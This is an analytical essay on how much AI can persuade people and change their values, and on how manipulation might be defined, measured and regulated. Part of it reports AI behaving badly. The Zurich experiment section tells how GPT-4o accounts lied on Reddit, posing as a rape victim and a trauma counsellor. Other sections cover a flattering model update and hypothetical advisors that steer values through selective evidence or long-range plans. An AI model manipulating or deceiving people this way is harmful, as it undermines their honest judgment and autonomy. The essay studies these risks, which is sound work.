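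The California ruling concerns feeds, but it may matter most for persuasion. A reward model that picks the most persuasive draft works rather like an algorithm that picks the next video. If higher courts agree that this kind of selection isn't speech, a ban on belief-change objectives would be much easier to defend. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling for protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

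The panellists disagreed about where to draw this line for chatbots. Barthold considered even a chatbot's readiness to agree with its user to be an expressive choice by the company, which would make it hard for a government to order a company to reduce flattery. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't, and that the hard part is telling which is which.

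### Chatbot rules for children

In Washington, critics of restrictions usually advise regulating narrowly. Ambrose (2026) does so in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and accepts that suicides and other harms show a need for effective rules, but argues that many of the bills copy measures meant for social media, define harm vaguely, and would cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults.

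Ambrose prefers transparency and targeted safeguards. Parents could mark a device as a child's, so that apps would block age-restricted content without collecting more personal data. Companies would offer better parental controls and disclose paid content. Lawmakers would set standards for AI that provides licensed professional services, and address conversations in which children talk about suicide. The paper advises against restricting content, checking every user's age, banning chatbots for all minors, relying on warning labels, and scapegoating sycophancy.

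These proposals would do little for the woman. Disclosing paid content would tell her about the supermarket's sausages, but "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference in the e-book experiment. Safeguards aimed at documented harms would miss most changes in values, because people whose values have changed seldom report a harm. The advice on sycophancy is hard to reconcile with the update OpenAI had to withdraw, which flattered users.

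### Replies to the objection

Supporters of restriction point out that free speech has survived existing legal limits on persuasion, but those limits are narrow. Fraud is illegal, but the Supreme Court has refused to extend the free-speech exceptions for fraud and defamation to all false statements. Malpractice suits require proof of an injury. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a will or a gift if someone in a position of trust wore down the giver's judgment, but it can't cancel a change of values.

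Supporters can also write viewpoint-neutral rules against covert methods. A law could forbid an AI from hiding its sponsor, posing as a human, or telling farmers and vegetarians opposite things. It would treat every chatbot in the table alike, since none of these tests depends on what people already believe. It would still allow the tactic that worked best in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, offering many facts, but opponents of restriction would see that as an advantage. However, disclosure can endanger unpopular groups. In the 1950s Alabama tried to make the civil rights group NAACP hand over its membership list, and the Supreme Court stopped it because exposure could have brought reprisals. A sponsorship rule would therefore be safer if it required AIs to name organisations but not individual donors.

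The hardest objection for opponents of restrictions to answer is that a few companies already decide which arguments people hear from AI. Anthropic, for example, decided that Claude wouldn't give its opinion on abortion by default. Courts would strike down a government rule that imposed the same limit on newspapers, but the First Amendment doesn't restrain private companies. Barthold's position would also protect many of these companies' choices from regulation.

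Opponents can answer that she can change her chatbot more easily than her government, and that a company can't fine or imprison her. This is true, but switching helps only if the alternatives differ, and leading models may share a bias about pigs that no company chose. And if AI output deserves protection because she has a right to hear arguments, a company has little excuse for secretly deciding which ones to leave out.

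## How much AI can change what people believe and value

The case for restricting AI persuasion is much weaker if AI hardly changes anyone's mind, whatever free speech law allows. In short text conversations, leading models now change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. It is less clear how much they change opinions in daily life, or how much they change values.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

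*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy from 0 to 100. A partner then argued for the statement in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants rated it again. The partner was either a person or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told the participants which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Effects are again in percentage points.

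The researchers tried hard to find persuasive people. They ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited elite debaters and let them choose the ten statements. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The top performers in each of these groups won up to £1,000.

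| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
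| Professional canvassers | 19 | The statements a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about half as many factual claims again per conversation. Their own effect rose by only about a point, which could be chance. (Compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.)

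Even the best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Humans who relied on stories or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

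### A slower, briefer AI

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

These limits cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense that it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and this relationship held for both humans and AI. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. These are correlations, but they fit the earlier *Science* study, in which telling models to focus on facts made them more persuasive.

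The result suggests a possible safeguard, a law limiting how much and how fast an AI may write when it is trying to persuade someone. Inspectors could easily check compliance by counting words and seconds, without deciding what manipulation is. In the experiment, such limits lowered the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as coached champions, and unlike them it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

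The experiment changed both speed and length, so it can't show which one a law should limit. The conversations had about as many turns as before, so the drop in claims must have come from the shorter messages. This suggests limiting length, although a slower pace may also give people time to think of objections. A limit on all chatbots would make them much less useful, because people like the woman who asks how pigs live want a full answer straight away. A limit would make more sense for campaign chatbots that contact people uninvited.

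Shorter messages would not be more accurate either. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the AI than on audiences.

These findings all concern opinions about policy, which can change when people learn new facts even if their values stay the same. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, much of the AI's effect probably comes from changing their factual beliefs rather than their values, though the researchers didn't measure values separately.

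### Pennies for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain what individual donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

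Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. People may also give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own savings. The conversations were typed, so canvassers lost any advantage they get from being seen and heard. The experiment does show that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers about policy, but asking for a monthly direct debit would be a much harder test.

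The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same statements, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

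An effect of 1.9 points is small, but it came from one conversation with a stranger ten months earlier. It also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. (The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.)

### Moral judgments in Hong Kong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* comes closest to measuring values, but it is a far smaller study. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong asked 53 people, with an average age of 23, to rate eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. For four situations, the chatbot had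 hidden instructions to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight situations a third time.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The averages below come from the 26 people it pushed in both directions.

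| | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Some of these changes, in both directions, could have happened without any persuasion. Suppose someone in a hurry gives the manager a 2 when they would usually give him a 4. Their next rating will probably be closer to 4 whatever the chatbot says. This is called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, every such correction would count as a success. The problem wouldn't show up in the neutral conversations, because they mixed high and low first ratings, whose corrections would cancel out.

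The study's supplement partly addresses regression to the mean by splitting the neutral situations into those people first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Right after the conversations, ratings had changed significantly for the situations the chatbot had argued about, but not for either neutral group. The difference was fairly clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). So regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

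The lasting effect is more doubtful. Over the next two weeks, the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, which the researchers interpret as lasting persuasion. But the high ratings in the neutral set fell during that time, although nobody had argued about them, so the difference between the two groups shrank. The researchers don't report whether the ratings the chatbot argued about changed more from the first day to the last than similar neutral ratings did, which is the comparison needed to tell whether the effect lasted.

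They also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their numbers don't support this well. The ratings after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly. For their overall measure of persuasion, the reported effect size rises from 0.181 to 0.413, but neither figure fits its test statistic. When the same people are compared under two conditions, the usual effect size is the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. By this measure, the effect shrank from about 0.49 (3.514/√51) right after the conversations to about 0.31 (2.081/√45) at follow-up.

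Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the chatbot trying to influence them. The claim that they were unaware is based on their finding the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, but people can like someone they know is trying to change their mind. Some participants may well have guessed, since they rated the same situation twice within minutes, with a conversation about it in between.

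Even the immediate changes may not have been changes in values. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot was supposed to bring up things like a person's motives and the pressures on them. A student who imagines the manager under pressure from his family may judge him less harshly and still disapprove of nepotism just as much. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved changed little and inconsistently, which also makes a deep change in values less likely. The study is reasonable evidence that five minutes with a chatbot can change how people judge a particular case, but weak evidence for the "lasting changes in human moral values" in its title.

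### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Political advertising is a useful benchmark for AI persuasion because campaigns can already buy it. A 2025 study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, tested 12 models around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates, and the conversations changed their preferences more than video advertisements usually do. Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). But the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with other participants, so the comparison is rough.

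Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. In August 2025 they randomly assigned participants to watch a real campaign advertisement, talk with one of four chatbots, or do neither. They measured the share of each group that supported a policy, whereas the experiments with debaters measured average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. An advertisement for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On a second issue, the chatbots raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. A technical fault had left that advertisement blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect by adjusting an earlier study's result for differences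 between the participants.

The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison therefore shows that a conversation persuades more than an advertisement, but not that AI persuades more per minute. The results also complicate the idea that facts persuade people. Telling the models to focus on information made no difference to their persuasiveness overall, and it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

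### Getting anyone to listen

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that outside experiments, getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. It cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching voters, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is modest for a technology that can write arguments for almost nothing.

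Few people seem to want to talk about politics with an AI. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 percent replied. Even if the chatbots had moved everyone who replied by 13.9 points, as the AI did in the experiments, the average across all the voters texted would have shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

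Tadepalli also looks for effects on the election as a whole. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because the advertisements weren't conversations and many other things affect an election. Tadepalli also cites foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them gained a real audience, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

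In October, Linch put AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median person and the median professional. This estimate covers much more than arguing in text, including building relationships and starting movements, and Linch gave more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's December essay on superhuman persuasion adds that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If AI were already better than their staff at most of the job, they would presumably have adopted it as quickly as software companies did.

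However, researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the AI's accounts did better than about 98 percent of the forum's users. The AI lied freely, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counsellor. The study was unethical. Its subjects weren't paid to take part, but they had come to the forum to hear arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention first.

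People might also learn to discount arguments from AI, but there is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. In experiments described in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's opinion as fixed, so they see no point in arguing with it and get less practice in defending their own view. The effect might be smaller for questions people care about more.

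### Years with the same advisor

Getting people's attention is mostly a problem for campaigns. The woman who is thinking about meat opens her advisor herself, several times a day, for help with recipes and tax forms. People who ignored a campaign's text messages may still have asked their own assistant about the election. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that these conversations can shift their views.

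The experiments may also understate how persuasive a trusted advisor can be, because their persuaders were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI might therefore not beat a friend or a family doctor, but someone who has relied on an AI assistant for two years also knows it well.

Fading matters less if the influence is repeated. Suppose an advisor moves someone's view by one point every month, and each shift fades at a steady rate. In the *Science* study, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month. At that rate, the total would level off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. The ten-month follow-up is consistent with slower fading. If about 83 percent were left after each month, the total would level off at about 6 points. An ordinary experiment could easily miss a monthly shift of one point. But the calculation assumes that the shifts add up,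 which nobody has tested. Arguments may stop working when people hear them again, or growing trust may make them work better.

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes studies that followed people's use of AI over time. Participants sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to an AI that acted moderately eager for a relationship with them. The studies measured attachment, not values, but they found a pattern that a single conversation would not have revealed.

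AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes two years of the institute's work, including dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Its finding that AI can outperform experts applies to short text conversations. It also lists reports of extremist groups using AI to increase recruitment and of state-linked actors using it to invent identities and get hired by Western companies. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

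The argument from long use shows only that short experiments could miss a change in values, not that one is happening. Most AI advisors have no instructions to push a particular view, and many small influences in different directions would largely cancel out, though a bias shared by all the leading models would not. Sharma and colleagues found that severe distortion was rare in real conversations, but they examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed a slow change spread over hundreds.

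In a better test, researchers would give several thousand volunteers one of two versions of an assistant for a year. For example, one version might mention animal welfare when it suggests a meat dish, while the other doesn't. The researchers would ask about the volunteers' values at the start, at the end, and six months after everyone had gone back to the same version. Volunteers would have to consent beforehand to the assistant possibly influencing their values, but telling them which values would probably affect the result. An AI company could learn something similar without adding any new influence by surveying users before and after updates that reach some of them months earlier than others.

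## Whether manipulation can be defined and measured

A year-long trial could show that an AI advisor had changed people's values, but not that it had manipulated them. An honest advisor that told thousands of people how pigs live would probably change some people's values too. To distinguish manipulation from honest influence, researchers need a definition they can apply to a real conversation. Philosophers have proposed several, but each either misses clear cases of manipulation or includes things hardly anyone would call manipulation.

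### A true reply about pork

Suppose the woman asks her AI advisor whether it matters that she eats pork. It replies that pigs can learn their names, that most farmed pigs never go outside, that many sows spend weeks in crates too narrow to turn round in, and that beans cost less than pork. All of this is true, and she stops buying pork. But the reply leaves out the farms that treat pigs well and everything thoughtful people say in defence of eating meat.

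One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as hypnosis does in films. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) argues that this is too narrow, because people who give in to a guilt trip have usually thought about it. A broader definition counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons, but that could include a graphic warning about smoking or dressing up for a job interview.

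Other philosophers see manipulation as trickery that puts something faulty into a person's mind. This could be a false belief, guilt that she has no reason to feel, or a fixation on something that hardly matters. Iago does this to Othello when he makes him jealous without cause. But a teenager who nags for a new phone until her father gives in hasn't tricked him. (Supporters of this definition also disagree about whether the belief must really be faulty or whether the manipulator only has to think so. It isn't clear what the second version would mean for a language model.)

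Nagging fits better with the view that manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. A doctor applies such pressure when she lets a patient know she will be upset if he refuses a drug. But this view doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition works well for apps and recommendation feeds, but it excludes manipulation that the target notices, as when a teenager manipulates her father and he knows exactly what she is doing.

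Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers most cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition will work. In his view, manipulation differs from ordinary influence by degree, and an influence is more manipulative the more typical features of manipulation it has, such as exploiting someone's weaknesses or being hard to see through.

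These philosophers mostly had human manipulators in mind. For AI, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking at incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An AI has an incentive if changing people increases its reward in training. It has intent if its behaviour fits a plan for reaching its objective and isn't just chance, which doesn't require it to have a mind. A tester could look for intent by changing the situation so that influencing people no longer helps the AI reach its objective, and seeing whether it stops. Covertness is how unaware people are of how the AI is trying to change them. Harm means that they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

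The reply about pork gets a different verdict from different definitions.

| Definition or test | Is the reply manipulative? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, because she thinks about the facts |
| Trickery | Yes, if she concludes that there is little to say for the other side |
| Pressure | No, because ignoring the reply costs her nothing |
| Hidden influence, or covertness | Yes, if she takes it for a balanced answer |
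| Incentive | Yes, if training rewarded replies that changed people's minds |
| Intent | Yes, if the advisor would have mentioned the better farms had leaving them out not helped to persuade her |
| Harm | Not compared with getting no reply, but perhaps compared with getting a balanced one |

Most of these verdicts depend on facts that aren't in the reply. If she had asked for the strongest case against eating pork, the same words wouldn't have tricked her or hidden anything. So someone who read only the text couldn't tell whether it was manipulative.

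Some of the missing facts are also hard to get. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether an AI tried to change them may prompt some to say yes. To measure harm, researchers need a baseline. A person's original views are a poor one because people change anyway, often for the better.

In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022), Anne Barnhill suggests spending less time on what counts as manipulation. When people call an influence manipulative, she would work out which feature of it worries them and whether it is really a problem. In the woman's case, the worrying feature is the omission, and she could deal with that by asking for the other side, as long as she suspected there was one.

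### A prosecutor who never lies

A rule against false statements wouldn't cover the reply about pork or some stronger kinds of influence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who reports every finding truthfully and still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

The judge in their example wants to reach the right verdict, and she considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. She therefore convicts when guilt is more likely than innocence, and in the model, she also convicts when the two are equally likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If the prosecutor ran a DNA test that settled every case, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100.

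The prosecutor does better with a weaker test. Suppose he only investigates whether the defendant was near the scene of the crime. All 30 guilty defendants were, but so were 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the scene | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Somewhere else | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the judge hears that a defendant was near the scene, the chance of guilt is 30/60, or 50 percent, so she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent. The prosecutor can't do better, because at least half of those she convicts must be guilty and there are only 30 guilty defendants. In general, if a share p of defendants is guilty and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least t, he can get her to convict at most a share p/t of all defendants, as long as p is below t. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent. If she insisted on 90 percent certainty,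 he could get her to convict only 33 percent.

The investigation doesn't help the judge. She reaches the right verdict in 70 of 100 cases, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but she would also have been right in 70 if she had acquitted everyone.

None of the philosophers' definitions clearly covers this case, where the problem is that someone with an interest in the verdict chose which question to investigate. The judge reasons perfectly, ends up with no false beliefs about the odds, and nobody pressures her. She also knows how the investigation works, so nothing is hidden from her.

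An AI advisor that looks things up for the woman makes the same kind of choice many times a day. To steer her away from a particular farm, it could search for past complaints and skip the latest inspection report. Unlike the judge, she could ask for the report herself or consult another advisor, but she would have to know the report existed. The model also assumes there is a fact to find out, such as whether the defendant is guilty. No test could settle how much a pig's suffering matters, so it would be even harder to show that an advisor had chosen the wrong evidence.

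Researchers have begun to study this game with AI. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), one language model plays the prosecutor, sometimes with guidance on strategy, and another plays the judge.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The January 2026 study of Claude users by Sharma and colleagues is the largest attempt to measure something like manipulation in everyday use. The researchers avoid that word and measure what they call disempowerment. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. Disempowerment doesn't require anyone to have intended it.

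A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this potential arises when people hand over moral questions to the AI, because its values could then override their own. They gave each conversation one of four ratings.

| Rating | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|
| None | Someone wonders whether to confront a friend, and the AI asks what matters most to them in the friendship |
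| Mild | Someone asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to a date, and the AI says yes |
| Moderate | Someone asks over eight messages whether they are selfish or should feel guilty in a family conflict about a wedding |
| Severe | Someone asks about divorce, parenting, work, politics and money, and says they trust the AI's judgment more than their own |

This scale mainly measures how much people delegate to the AI rather than how much it influences them. An advisor that gradually changed the woman's mind while she asked only about recipes could get the lowest rating. The reply about pork might not count as a value judgment problem either, though a separate scale for distorted beliefs lists biased information as grounds for a moderate rating.

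The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as ordinary coding, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on seven scales, three for distortion and four for factors that might make it more likely, such as emotional attachment. Models also wrote summaries of groups of similar conversations, so that nobody had to read users' messages. In a separate check, the screening step wrongly discarded about 12 percent of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

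To test the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also can't measure how often two people would agree, which matters a good deal for a question like whether someone's values are authentic.

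Severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common, at 0.076 percent. For illustration, the researchers assume a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, in which case at least 10,000 a day would have severe potential for distorted value judgments. They also grouped 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe on value judgments, about one in 190 of the sample. In these, the AI most often judged someone's character, typically that of a person in the user's life.

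Counting all three kinds, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The rates also rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, but the researchers couldn't tell why. People may have changed what they talked about, or different people may have started giving ratings.

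The researchers looked for actual distortion as well as the potential for it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They found no distorted value judgments, but a case counted only if the user expressed regret or discomfort about a value and blamed the AI's influence for it. The rules excluded "genuine moral learning", in which someone thinks about the AI's view and comes to hold it as their own, even if this changes their position. They also excluded cases where the AI helped people put existing values into words or corrected a factual mistake that a moral view depended on.

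Without some exclusion of this kind, every good conversation about ethics would count as damage. But the rules treat clarity or relief about a new view as a sign of genuine learning, and the woman whose advisor reassured her until her doubts faded would feel both. The researchers also never found a real example to test their instructions for detecting distorted value judgments. The count of zero therefore shows very little about how often such distortion happens.

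The study also tested for something close to what Carroll and colleagues mean by incentive. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited an AI to take over someone's judgment, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times, and the researchers checked which answers a standard reward model preferred. Choosing the preferred answers did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. That is somewhat reassuring, because users rated conversations with potential for distortion more favorably than average. But the AI that graded these answers was unreliable. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer that trained a model against this grader might mostly teach the model to add such phrases.

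### What two companies watch for

While the Claude study looked at how people use a model that is already available, Google DeepMind also tests whether a model could do serious damage if misused. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the framework it uses to identify and reduce severe risks from its models. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts. The company told Axios that its tests include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory, and used its evaluations to test Gemini 3 Pro.

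This threshold is reasonable for detecting a deliberate campaign, but it fits value reflection poorly. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse. If an AI advisor learned from users' ratings to soothe away their moral doubts, nobody would be misusing it, and if users became slightly more complacent about the treatment of pigs, that probably wouldn't count as high stakes. The company also decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 version, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

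OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion through other means, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. Such rules let the company shut down a campaign it discovers, but they don't require it to measure a model's persuasiveness before release.

### When the AI persuades the judges

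Most of these measurements need a judge whose opinion the AI hasn't changed, and such a judge might be hard to find if AI persuasion is superhuman. A conversation that persuades the woman could also persuade an expert who reads it to decide whether it was fair. An AI judge might be harder to persuade, but it might share the first AI's blind spots. One safeguard would be to have some judges read the conversation while others see only a plain list of what the AI claimed and what it left out. If the judges who read the conversation approved of it far more often, it had probably persuaded them.

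The definitions also become harder to apply as AI systems become more capable. Defining manipulation as hidden influence becomes far too broad, because no user could easily find out why such a system had chosen one sentence over another. Carroll and colleagues note that even designers don't fully understand what their systems are doing. By this definition, an excellent AI physics teacher might be manipulating its pupils. Defining manipulation as trickery requires someone to know which beliefs are faulty. If the AI understands a question better than anyone who checks its work, a judge may be unable to tell a good argument from a trick.

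An AI's incentives can also change while its training stays the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI with little power to change people gains little by trying, while one that can change them easily has more reason to try. A reward based on users' approval might therefore be fairly safe for a weak model but dangerous for a strong one.

A model can learn from ratings and training text to manipulate people without anyone planning it, so it may be impossible to attribute intent to anyone. In the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Massimiliano Cappuccio and two co-authors describe online manipulation that results from maximising engagement as something like collective action, which no individual's intentions explain.

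Klenk's definition works better here. He counts influence as manipulative if the influencer doesn't care whether it gives people reasons for what they end up thinking or doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this could apply to technology too. It fits a reward model that picks whichever draft will change someone's mind most, since the score doesn't depend on whether the draft contains a good reason. But it might also fit almost any chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, including ones that mostly give good advice.

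A long plan is even harder to detect. Suppose an advisor gives the woman 12 pieces of advice over a year, each time choosing from three equally good replies. That gives it 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences. If it can predict where each would lead, it can pick the one that ends with her caring least about animals. A judge who examined any single reply would correctly find that it was as good as the alternatives. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommendation systems, which can't get someone addicted in one step but might over many.

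### Doing without a definition

Regulators and researchers could accept that they will never agree on a definition of manipulation and use a substitute. They could ban specific techniques, compare a person's conclusion with the one she would have reached under fair conditions, or look for suspicious patterns across many users.

A list of banned techniques is the easiest to apply. It might forbid an AI from inventing a deadline, posing as a human, or making users feel guilty for ending a conversation. Companies would know in advance what to avoid, and testers could search transcripts for it. But the list would cover only techniques that people had already noticed, and an AI trained to persuade could learn others. It would also miss the reply about pork, since no sensible list could ban mentioning some facts and not others.

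Comparing people's views with those they would reach under fair conditions comes closer to what people care about. Researchers could give some users the advisor's ordinary answers and others a balanced briefing, time to think, and a chance to question both a farmer and a campaigner. If the two groups ended up with very different views of pork, the researchers would need to explain why the ordinary answers had that effect. The same comparison would expose the prosecutor, because the judge convicts 60 defendants after the prosecutor's investigation but would have convicted 30 with full information. However, somebody has to decide which conditions are fair, which raises the same objection that officials would favour their own side. There may also be no single view that a person would reach under fair conditions. If people partly construct their values as they go, two equally fair briefings could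 lead the woman to different views.

An auditor could use statistics to test for manipulation without judging whether any particular conversation was manipulative. The auditor could compare 10,000 users of one advisor with 10,000 similar users of another, or have the company assign people to two versions at random. With groups of that size, the auditor would have a good chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in the share of users who think eating meat is wrong. A difference alone wouldn't prove manipulation, since one advisor may simply be better informed. But if users became more accepting of eating meat whenever a meat company sponsored the advisor, and not otherwise, better information would be an unlikely explanation.

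| Case | List of banned techniques | Fair conditions | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
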